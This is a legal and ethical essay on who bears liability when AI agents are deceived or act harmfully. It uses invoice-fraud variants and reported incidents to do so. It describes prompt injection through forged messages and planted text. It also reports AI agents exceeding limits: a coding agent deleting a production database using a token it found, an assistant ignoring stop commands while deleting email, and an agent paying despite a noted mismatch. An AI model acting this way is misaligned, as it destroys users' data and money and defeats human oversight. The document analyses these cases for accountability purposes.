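A claimant would argue that the published rates prove the harm was foreseeable. The developer might first answer that a criminal caused the loss. Courts often accept that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but not when the defendant's job was to guard against that kind of crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders escaped at night from an island where three officers were meant to be supervising them, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the escape and the damage were the likely result of careless supervision. A developer that sells a model to read emails from strangers is in a similar position, because some of those emails will come from thieves.

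The developer's better answer is that nobody knows how to build a model that attackers cannot deceive. Many American courts will not call a design defective unless the claimant can point to a reasonable alternative. An old exception also covers products that are useful but unavoidably unsafe. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which had serious side effects but prevented a disease that was nearly always fatal. Its makers were not liable for those side effects if they prepared it properly and gave adequate warnings.

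The claimant and the developer both have a point. The model's weakness may be impossible to fix, but how much harm it causes depends on the safeguards around the model. Meta, for example, offers separate software that screens what an agent reads and audits what it does. On a public set of 97 tasks, this software cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent, according to VentureBeat. A court could therefore blame a developer for failing to limit the harm, even if it excused the failure to fix the weakness.

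How much containment the developer owes is partly a question of cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

A failure rate that is tolerable for one user may not be tolerable for the company that supplies all of them. Suppose, with neater figures than courts usually have, that a safeguard would cost the AI company £1 million a year and that each of its 5,000 customers can expect to lose £40,000 to fraud once in 50 years. Each customer's expected loss is £800 a year, far too little to justify the safeguard alone, but the total is £4 million a year. A safeguard that prevented half of those losses would save £2 million a year, so leaving it out would be careless.

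A developer that measures a small risk, publishes it and keeps reducing it is unlikely to be criminally reckless. Moral blame depends more on candour. A company can sell an imperfect product without shame if its customers know the flaws, but it would deserve blame for hiding its test results from them, even if no attacker ever exploited those flaws.

### Negligence, design and warnings in the invoice case

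The manufacturer that lost £40,000 would have trouble suing the AI company. It bought the invoice service from the software firm and probably has no contract with the AI company. When the parties have no contract, English courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and many American states have a similar rule. More likely, the manufacturer would sue the software firm under their contract, and the software firm would pursue the AI company under its own contract with that company.

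If the manufacturer gets past this obstacle and sues for negligence, it has to show that the AI company owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and thereby caused the loss. In variant A, the claim would probably fail. The forgery was flawless, a human employee accepted it, and the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would have exposed the fraud, but adopting that procedure is up to the service or its user, because a developer can't train it into a model that may be unable to make calls.

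The claim against the AI company is more promising in Variant B because the agent recorded that the name did not match and then paid. Mao and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes take an action after citing the evidence against it. A reasonable developer that expects its model to handle payments would test for this behavior and try to train it out. The AI company could reply that the software firm was better placed to prevent the loss, since a few lines of code could have blocked any payment with a mismatched name. That would be a good reason for the software firm to bear more of the loss, but it doesn't show that the AI company took reasonable care.

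A claim for defective design concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. American courts are still working out whether a model is a product, so the claimant would have to persuade the court that it is. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot, but only those that concerned defects in the app. In variant A, no obvious alternative model would have refused to pay without also refusing many genuine suppliers. In variant B, the alternative is a model that stops and asks when it notices a mismatch. Mao and colleagues found that a rule in the instructions cut the damage their agents did by about two-thirds, which suggests that a better design would have taken little effort. But whoever deploys a model can add such a rule, so the defect may lie in the invoice service rather than the model.

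According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, would instead treat flawed or substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in one bottle from a sound production line. This would help claimants because they would not need to describe a better design. However, they would need to show that bad data caused the agent's mistake, and nothing in variant A or B suggests that it did.

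The third kind of claim is failure to warn. Developers already say publicly that attackers can deceive their models, so a general warning would not help the manufacturer much. Trade publications also advise buyers on precautions. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends keeping human approval mandatory for payments. In variant A, an employee approved the new details, so a warning would not have changed the outcome.

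In variant B, the useful warning would have been the more specific one that the model may detect a discrepancy and proceed anyway. If the AI company had seen this in its own tests and kept quiet, failure to warn could be the manufacturer's strongest claim, because the warning would have cost almost nothing and the software firm had no easy way to discover the problem itself. The AI company would not have had to warn the manufacturer directly. American courts often hold that a drug company has done enough if it properly warns the prescribing doctor, and a software firm that builds payment systems is a comparable intermediary.

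### The Reasonable Agent standard

Judges may struggle to decide whether a developer trained its model carefully enough. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that they look for specific features instead. Under this "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer would have to provide four things:

- a gate that describes any high-risk act and gets a person's confirmation first, where high-risk means irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or affecting third parties
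- information about sources and uncertainty whenever someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision
- regular checks, as the agent works, that it is still pursuing what the user wanted
- tamper-evident logs of its instructions, actions and approvals

The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied what people have to share to act together. Their plans have to fit together, and each person has to respond to what the others do. Yao worries that people stop checking an AI agent because it behaves as though it shares plans in this sense, though Yao does not claim that it does.

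One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning it had agreed on his behalf to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. He had authorized the goal but had never seen how the agent planned to achieve it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may have to pay if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

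The contractor comparison is helpful up to a point. When a contractor's methods injure someone, the contractor pays. An AI agent cannot pay, but that doesn't mean its developer should, any more than a college should pay for injuries caused by a contractor it trained. Yao needs the further argument that the developer or deployer built the agent's powers and could have limited them. That argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on the comparison. It also leaves open whether the developer or the deployer should pay, which is the main thing they would dispute in the invoice case.

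None of Yao's four main examples involves an attacker either. In variant A the confirmation gate worked as intended, and the employee approved the payment details because he saw the same forgery as the agent. This kind of gate protects users against an agent that misunderstands them, but much less against a lie that would fool them too. The standard works better in variant B. A check at the moment of payment should have tested whether the money was still going to a supplier, and the log is the only reason anyone knows about the mismatch.

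Yao accepts that the standard is untested. People may get used to confirmation requests and click through them, and too many displays of uncertainty may overload them. Developers and deployers also control the logs that claimants would need, so Yao argues that courts should hold missing or selective logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. That would give developers a good reason to keep records, including ones that show an agent ignoring a warning.

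### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and several co-authors argue in the *Fordham Law Review* that developers should design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would serve the user's goals. According to The Regulatory Review, they would impose legal duties on the agents themselves without necessarily making them legal persons. They think such agents are feasible because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. Future agents might find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and ask for help with hard cases, so nobody would have to translate every statute into code.

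This would be valuable against a user who wants an accomplice, but less so against a liar, because whether an act is legal often depends on facts that the liar has falsified. The agent in variant A thought it was paying a supplier, which is lawful. In variant B, a law-following agent might have done better if it had the ordinary duty to take reasonable care with other people's money.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's respect for the law. The warehouse agent that cut the power to the vaccines was obeying a forged message from the fire service. An agent that takes legal duties seriously might be especially responsive to a fake court order or police request, unless its developer also teaches it to check where such documents come from.

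It is also unclear what it means to place a duty on something that cannot pay damages or go to prison. The duty could still be useful as a benchmark. A court might ask whether an agent did what the law would have required of a person, and treat a failure as evidence against whoever built or deployed it. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's proposal, and it doesn't require deciding what the agent owes.

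Other scholars would put the duty on the developer from the start. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent after someone else starts instructing it. The Regulatory Review reports that she would adapt the duty of loyalty to account for them. Her theory fits a developer that secretly steers a shopping agent towards its business partners. It fits the invoice case less well, because a developer isn't being disloyal to anyone when a forgery deceives its model.

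### What California and the European Union have enacted

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused it autonomously. In variant B, the AI company and the software firm could not escape liability by pointing out that nobody told the agent to ignore the mismatch.

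The statute removes one excuse and creates no new liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The AI company could therefore blame the thief, the software firm or the manufacturer. As Yao points out, the statute doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the parties.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for the harms it covers. Adopted in 2024, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A maker is liable, without proof of carelessness, if its product causes damage because it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which matters for a company whose model is part of another firm's service.

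Under Article 13, a maker's liability does not shrink when a third party's act contributes to the damage alongside the defect. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If an attacker's planted text tricked a home assistant into erasing a family's photographs, and the assistant was defective, its maker would owe the family full compensation but could try to recover the money from the attacker. A court may reduce the award only if the family, or someone for whom they are responsible, was also at fault.

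The family would still have to prove that the assistant was defective. Makers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this would not cover susceptibility to deception, which developers measure and publish. A maker can still argue that people are not entitled to expect perfect resistance to deception when every expert says that it is impossible. Warnings can support this argument only to a limited extent because, under the preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court would probably consider what the assistant could do after someone deceived it, and ask why it could erase everything without a backup.

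The manufacturer in the invoice case would get nothing from the directive, even if it moved to France. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, not for purely financial loss. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and it excludes data used for professional purposes even if they are also used privately. Member states have to pass laws implementing the directive by 9 December. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. States also have some freedom to remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, so the same claim may have different outcomes in different countries.

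### The suits against OpenAI

American courts could now decide what developers should foresee. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The state also claims the company knew its safeguards and monitoring were inadequate.

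California's main evidence of foreseeability is OpenAI's earlier incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the incidents suggest that OpenAI had notice of the danger, and the undisclosed ones support the separate allegation that it misled the public. California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

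OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This reply may help the company less than it hopes, because every lab can foresee a problem that they all have. Being as careful as competitors is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

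Nobody had deceived the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the case will not directly settle who pays when someone deceives an agent. But a ruling that past incidents made the attack foreseeable would help people harmed when an agent believes planted text, because they could cite published failure rates to argue that their harm was foreseeable too. A ruling for OpenAI might hurt them less than that ruling would help, since a judge could decide that an agent escaping from a test environment is less predictable than one falling for a trick that developers test for every few months.

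OpenAI had been sued before California filed its case. According to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by late September, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Florida had sued in June over harm to ChatGPT users. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. This is also an argument about foreseeability, but it relies on what people told OpenAI, whereas California's relies on what OpenAI's own agents had done.

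### Lawsuits or new rules?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits like these to new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

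The case for relying on lawsuits is that developers know far more about their models than legislators do, so if they have to pay for the damage, they can work out the cheapest way to prevent it. But this works only if the courts will make them pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable under current law. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also identifies gaps in the law, especially for model developers. In the invoice case, the rule against recovering purely financial loss could also protect the AI company, even if it had been careless.

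Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close such gaps. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make even a careful developer liable. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which is aimed at consumer agents, would require records of what agents do and require users' permission to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.

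The choice between the first two approaches matters when a weakness cannot be cured. Under a rule of reasonable care, a developer that has taken every sensible precaution pays nothing for the deceptions that still succeed, so it has little reason to consider how widely it sells the model. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about negligence generally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Strict liability would make the developer consider those losses before offering the model for another kind of work, such as moving money. But users who expect the developer to pay may take less care, unless their own carelessness reduces what they can recover.

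## What do the deployer and the user owe for the powers they gave?

The AI company in the invoice case had no control over how much money its model could move. The software firm decided which settings to offer, and the manufacturer decided how to use them. These decisions caused no harm until an attacker sent a forged notice.

### Careless grants of power

Courts have long held people liable for putting something dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), a man sent a young servant girl to fetch his loaded gun and asked the person keeping it to remove the priming powder first. That person did, but the gun was still loaded. The girl, who had some reason to think it was harmless, playfully pointed it at a child and pulled the trigger, and it went off and injured him. The owner had to pay damages because he had loaded the gun and should have made it safe before anyone else handled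 it.

A business makes a similar mistake if it gives an AI agent more access than the task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with the least access needed for the job. The manufacturer sometimes owes a supplier £40,000, so the £50,000 limit is hard to criticize, but its agent didn't need the power to send that much to an account it had never paid before. If the service had capped the first payment to a new account at £500 and blocked further payments until someone rang the supplier to check that it had arrived, the manufacturer would probably have lost only £500.

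Steps that nobody can undo need the most protection. A second person can confirm them, or the system can delay them for a day or two so people have time to notice a mistake. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a coding tool at Amazon that decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI. That may be a fair defence of the tool, but it puts the fault on whoever configured the access.

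Blame for giving an agent too much access is usually moral or civil. It is not normally a crime in itself, though if somebody died as a result, an English prosecutor could consider a charge of gross negligence manslaughter.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file.

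PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway, the company that hosted its data, let such tokens do much more, including delete live data. The agent sent one command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the database was gone nine seconds later. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the command deleted those too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, later reported that the company had recovered the data.

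When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Agents readily accept blame, so its explanation is weak evidence of what it treated as true at the time. If the explanation is accurate, the agent's false belief came from its own guess.

Suppose instead that an attacker had planted a note in the test files saying that the volume was a spare copy. The agent would have had a better excuse, and prosecutors would have had someone to charge. But the token would have been just as powerful and the backups would still have been on the same volume, so the people who made those choices would have been just as careless.

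It is harder to divide the blame for that carelessness between PocketOS and Railway. PocketOS left the token where its agent could find it, but Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. Railway was better placed to know that. Its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, while the interface that programs use deleted data at once. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay there, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* adds that the company is reconsidering how it limits tokens. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. But PocketOS bears some responsibility, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a company whose customers depend on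 its data should find out where the backups are.

Railway doesn't fit neatly into the role of developer, deployer, user or attacker, because it did not train the model, build the coding tool, set the task or lie to anyone. Investigators who looked only at those four roles would have missed the company that supplied the most dangerous power.

### When employers pay for employees' mistakes

A claim that someone granted power carelessly requires proof of carelessness. Under vicarious liability, however, an employer must pay for civil wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well.

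The classic exception comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked a man down. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". Disobedience alone does not amount to a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus despite written orders not to, and the company still had to pay because he was doing his job, though badly.

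The case of Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, is a modern example of a frolic. The company gave him payroll data to pass to its external auditors, and he published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable because, although the job had given him the opportunity, he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

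A deceived employee is usually still doing her job, because she is trying to serve her employer even though she has the facts wrong. In *Bayley v Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway* (1873), a porter violently pulled a passenger out of a carriage because he mistakenly thought it was the wrong one. The railway was liable because getting passengers into the right carriages was part of the porter's work. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* reaches a similar result by excluding from the scope of employment an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

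The shopping centre guard was likewise protecting shoppers, so her employer would owe the man in the green jacket compensation for his wrist if she was careless. If she was careful, English civil law would probably clear her, leaving no wrong for her employer to answer for. An employer is therefore not vicariously liable every time its staff act on a lie they believe.

### Is an AI agent enough like an employee?

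Suppose the cold store in the warehouse example belongs to a clinic next door, which shares the warehouse's power supply. A forged fire service message persuades the warehouse's AI agent to cut the power, and the clinic's vaccines spoil. If a night manager had carelessly fallen for the same message, the warehouse company would have to compensate the clinic. It seems unfair for the clinic to get nothing just because the company replaced the manager with software.

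The usual reasons for vicarious liability also support the clinic, since the company controls what its agent can do and benefits from its work. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned valves and flooded part of a dry dock. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because a business should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities. Being deceived is likewise a characteristic risk of software that acts on messages from strangers.

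The main legal objection is that an employer is normally liable for a wrong the employee has committed, and software cannot commit one because it owes nobody a duty of care. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a careful employee would have done what the agent did. That would require a change in the law, though Ayres and Balkin's proposal takes a similar approach.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to treating software as a human agent. Agency depends on one person agreeing to act for another, and employers manage people with incentives and penalties that don't work on software. They would use agency law to identify problems, such as an agent exceeding its authority or serving someone else's interests, and solve them through engineering. Their main tool is the API, the interface through which programs send each other requests. A well-designed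 API can refuse a request however many times the agent repeats it, which arguably makes it a stronger control than any threat of dismissal.

The PocketOS case shows the appeal of this idea and its main weakness. A different API would have prevented the deletion, but the one Railway had built carried it out without any check. Engineering can reduce accidents, but someone still has to bear the losses from those that happen.

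Product law might fit better because it already deals with things that fail, but it mainly applies to the companies that make and sell a product. The clinic could sue the agent's makers for a defect. The law wouldn't cover the warehouse company, which chose to give the agent control of the power, unless that company had built the agent itself.

The frolic exception, which protects an employer when an employee goes off on business of his own, would also almost never protect a company that deploys an agent, because an agent has no grudge to pursue or friend to visit. The nearest equivalent is an agent that obeys a planted command and works entirely for the attacker. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a thief took a minibus that the bus company had left unattended with the key inside, and killed a cyclist. The bus company was not liable. A business might rely on that case if an attacker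 took over its agent. But the comparison is weaker if the business connected the agent to its inbox, because it chose to let strangers influence the agent, and London Country Bus had not asked strangers to use the minibus.

Courts may often be able to decide these cases under ordinary negligence law, without settling the broader question of blame. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay, because the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

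Employer-style liability would make a difference where a business chose its agent carefully and limited it sensibly, but the agent still did something no careful employee would do. In that situation, the case for liability is strong if the victim is an outsider like the clinic, which had no say in how the business used the agent. It is weaker if the victim is the manufacturer in the invoice case, which chose the service and was benefiting from it.

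### Deployers set defaults, users set tasks

Even if the rule carries over, a court would have to decide who counts as the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone by driving it carelessly. The hirers could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still responsible for him. On the same reasoning, the software firm would be responsible for how its agent checks an invoice, even though the manufacturer decides which invoices to pay.

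The deployer also chooses the defaults, which many users never change. If the approval setting had been off when the manufacturer bought the service, and mentioned only deep in a manual, the software firm would bear most of the blame for its staying off. A manager who turned it off after reading a clear warning would be responsible for that choice.

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint, expecting a draft reply. The agent has access to customer records and outgoing email, and its makers have set it to send messages without confirmation. If it emails private information to the customer, the employee's request explains very little of the harm. Brinsa would ask who created each condition that led to the harm, who could reasonably have prevented it, and what each party knew and told its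 customers.

Users can set limits in words, but they depend on the deployer's software to enforce them. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an assistant called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Its memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages. It ignored several stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to shut the process down by hand. Her instruction was clear and sensible, so it would be unfair to blame her for its wording. It is more reasonable to criticize her for giving the power to delete her mail to an assistant she could not reliably stop.

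### What an approval is worth

Users who click "approve" take on blame for what follows if they could see what they were approving, had reason to doubt it, and were free to refuse. Suppose the invoice service had shown an employee that the name on the new account did not match the supplier's. Approving the payment anyway would be careless, or reckless if he thought it might well be a fraud. If the agent had found the mismatch but the approval screen left it out, the software firm would be to blame for hiding a fact the employee needed.

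In variant A, the employee's approval adds almost nothing, because he saw the same forgery as the agent. He isn't to blame for being deceived by it, though his manager might be for treating his approval as a safeguard. An approval can help only if the person giving it has information the attacker doesn't control, such as a phone number that was on file before the notice arrived.

An approval can bind the person who gives it even when it does little to catch mistakes. Fiona Philipp's instructions to her bank, for example, bound her.

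Approval can also mean less when users are asked for it repeatedly. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding tool approved 93 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but someone who has approved the last fifty is unlikely to read the next one closely. If a deployer asks for approval of everything, users are more likely to miss the warnings that matter.

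Huang also points out that users authorize whole tasks, such as building a database, while agents ask permission for single operations. The harm lies in the overall result, so a record could show 47 approvals for steps that each looked sensible but together destroyed the user's data. Huang complains that official rules don't address this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying whether people should oversee operations or outcomes. Singapore's framework for agentic AI calls for organizations to limit permissions, make people accountable and monitor agents continuously, but Huang thinks it still relies too much on spotting dangerous moments in advance.

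One remedy is to have the user approve the intended result before the agent starts. That would help when an agent departs from what its user wanted, but it would not have protected the manufacturer, which wanted to pay a supplier and whose agent believed it was doing so.

### The switched-off setting

The manager in variant C looks more blameworthy than anyone in variant A, because he switched off a safeguard. But the employee in A accepted an equally good forgery. Whether switching off the safeguard made any difference depends on what the employee would have had to do if it had been left on.

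| What the approval step required | Would it have stopped the payment in variant C? |
|---|---|
| Read the notice | Almost certainly not |
| Compare the notice with the supplier's earlier letters | Probably not, because the forgery was flawless |
| Ask the bank for the name on the new account | Yes, if the account was in another name |
| Ring the supplier on a number already on file | Very probably |

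A civil court would treat this as a question of causation. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor carelessly failed to examine a man who turned out to have arsenic poisoning. His widow lost her claim because he would have died even if the doctor had seen him promptly. If the software firm blames the manufacturer for the loss, and the approval step only required someone to read the notice, the manufacturer can likewise argue that the loss would have happened anyway.

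To show that the manager's decision caused the loss, the software firm has to show that the approval step he or she switched off would have exposed a flawless forgery. If it would have, the firm has a strong defence, provided it also warned customers about the danger of switching the step off. But if a competent forger would have got past the step anyway, the manager's decision made no difference, and the manufacturer may ask why the firm sold it such a poor safeguard.

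Moral blame depends less on what would have happened otherwise. The manager didn't know that the next forgery would be flawless. His decision also exposed the company to crude forgeries, which an employee probably would have caught, so he deserves some criticism even if the decision made no difference this time.

The supplier has the simplest claim. It is still owed £40,000, because paying a thief does not settle a debt to someone else, and it doesn't have to prove anyone was careless.

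### Users who lie to their own agents

Some users deceive an agent because they want it to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests. They were users because they gave Claude its task, but they were also attackers who created its false belief to bring about the break-ins.

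Being a user gives such a person no extra protection. Nobody can authorize an attack on someone else's computers, so his permission to the agent is invalid. He is also easier to convict than an outsider who plants a lie and waits to see what happens, because his instructions show what he wanted. Like the hoax caller, he can't use the mistake he caused as an excuse.

Some people lie to agents without meaning any harm. An engineer who is tired of an agent's questions might tell it that a client has approved a change, when he hasn't asked but expects the client to agree. If the change destroys the client's records, the engineer isn't an attacker, but he may have been reckless, and he can hardly blame the agent for believing him.

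If the liar is an employee, his employer may have to pay as well. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her cottages over to him. The firm was liable even though he had acted only for himself, because it had put him in charge of that kind of business with clients. A company that lets a clerk handle customers' money through an AI agent could be liable in the same way if he lied to the agent to steal from a customer. If he stole from the company itself, there would be no outside victim to compensate.

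### The hammer and the log

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, spoke about who answers for AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea that agents are beings with their own desires that break loose. He called them tools and said, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

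Comparing the agent to a hammer works well when a user lies to it to get harm done. It works less well when an outsider deceives someone else's agent, because more than one person is then directing it. In the invoice case, the manufacturer told its agent to pay suppliers, and the thief tricked it into paying him.

Ferguson also said that when AI companies claim an agent escaped their control, the audit trails show that people had told it to do what it did. This is partly true of the Claude break-ins, where Anthropic's instructions called for an attack, though not on the companies Claude broke into. The claim doesn't fit PocketOS well, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Brinsa notes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

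As Brinsa points out, Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his earlier views were more cautious than his hammer remark suggests. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable for a product others could misuse unless it knows or has reason to know that a customer will misuse it. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. A deployer that gives an agent broad powers might therefore face more legal risk from its promises about safeguards than from granting those powers.

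Consumer protection law may cover cases that hacking law does not. The legal scholar Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, partly because they require proof of intent, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended harm. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

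Zweifel-Keegan concludes from Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails that companies will need permanent logs of who authorized each task, which permissions they gave the agent and which limits applied. The FTC has made no such rule. Once the relevant part of the EU's AI Act applies, firms that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, but an agent that pays invoices probably doesn't count as high-risk.

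Many businesses would struggle to produce such logs. Huang cites figures suggesting that only 28 per cent of organizations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. Failing to keep a log is a different kind of fault from giving an agent too much power, because it seldom causes the loss and mainly prevents the victim from proving who caused it.

Courts have an old remedy for missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Yao's proposal on missing logs applies the same idea, though a company with a good explanation for the gap should have a chance to give it.

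In variant C, no employee of the manufacturer looked at the forged notice before the agent paid, so the log may be the only evidence of what the agent checked. The software firm probably holds that log, and it is also the company the manufacturer is most likely to sue. Before letting the agent make any payments, a careful user would insist on receiving its own copy.

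## How can the blame be divided in numbers?

Even with a complete log, the manufacturer, the software firm and the AI company could argue about how much of the £40,000 each should bear. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for measuring moral blame, and courts and regulators have rules for dividing a civil loss. A criminal court convicts or acquits each defendant separately, so criminal guilt doesn't need to be divided.

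### Who could have changed the outcome?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, any one of his supporters could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, none of them could have changed it alone, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have to change before one person's act decided the outcome. If the smallest such number is *k*, that person's degree of responsibility is:

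1/(*k* + 1)

In the 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 and each of Mr B's supporters scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one more switch could defeat him, so *k* is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

Suppose the invoice service accepts new bank details if either of two employees approves them, and both approve the forgery. Each scores 1/2, because one employee's refusal would have mattered only if the other had refused too. If the service needs both approvals, each scores 1.

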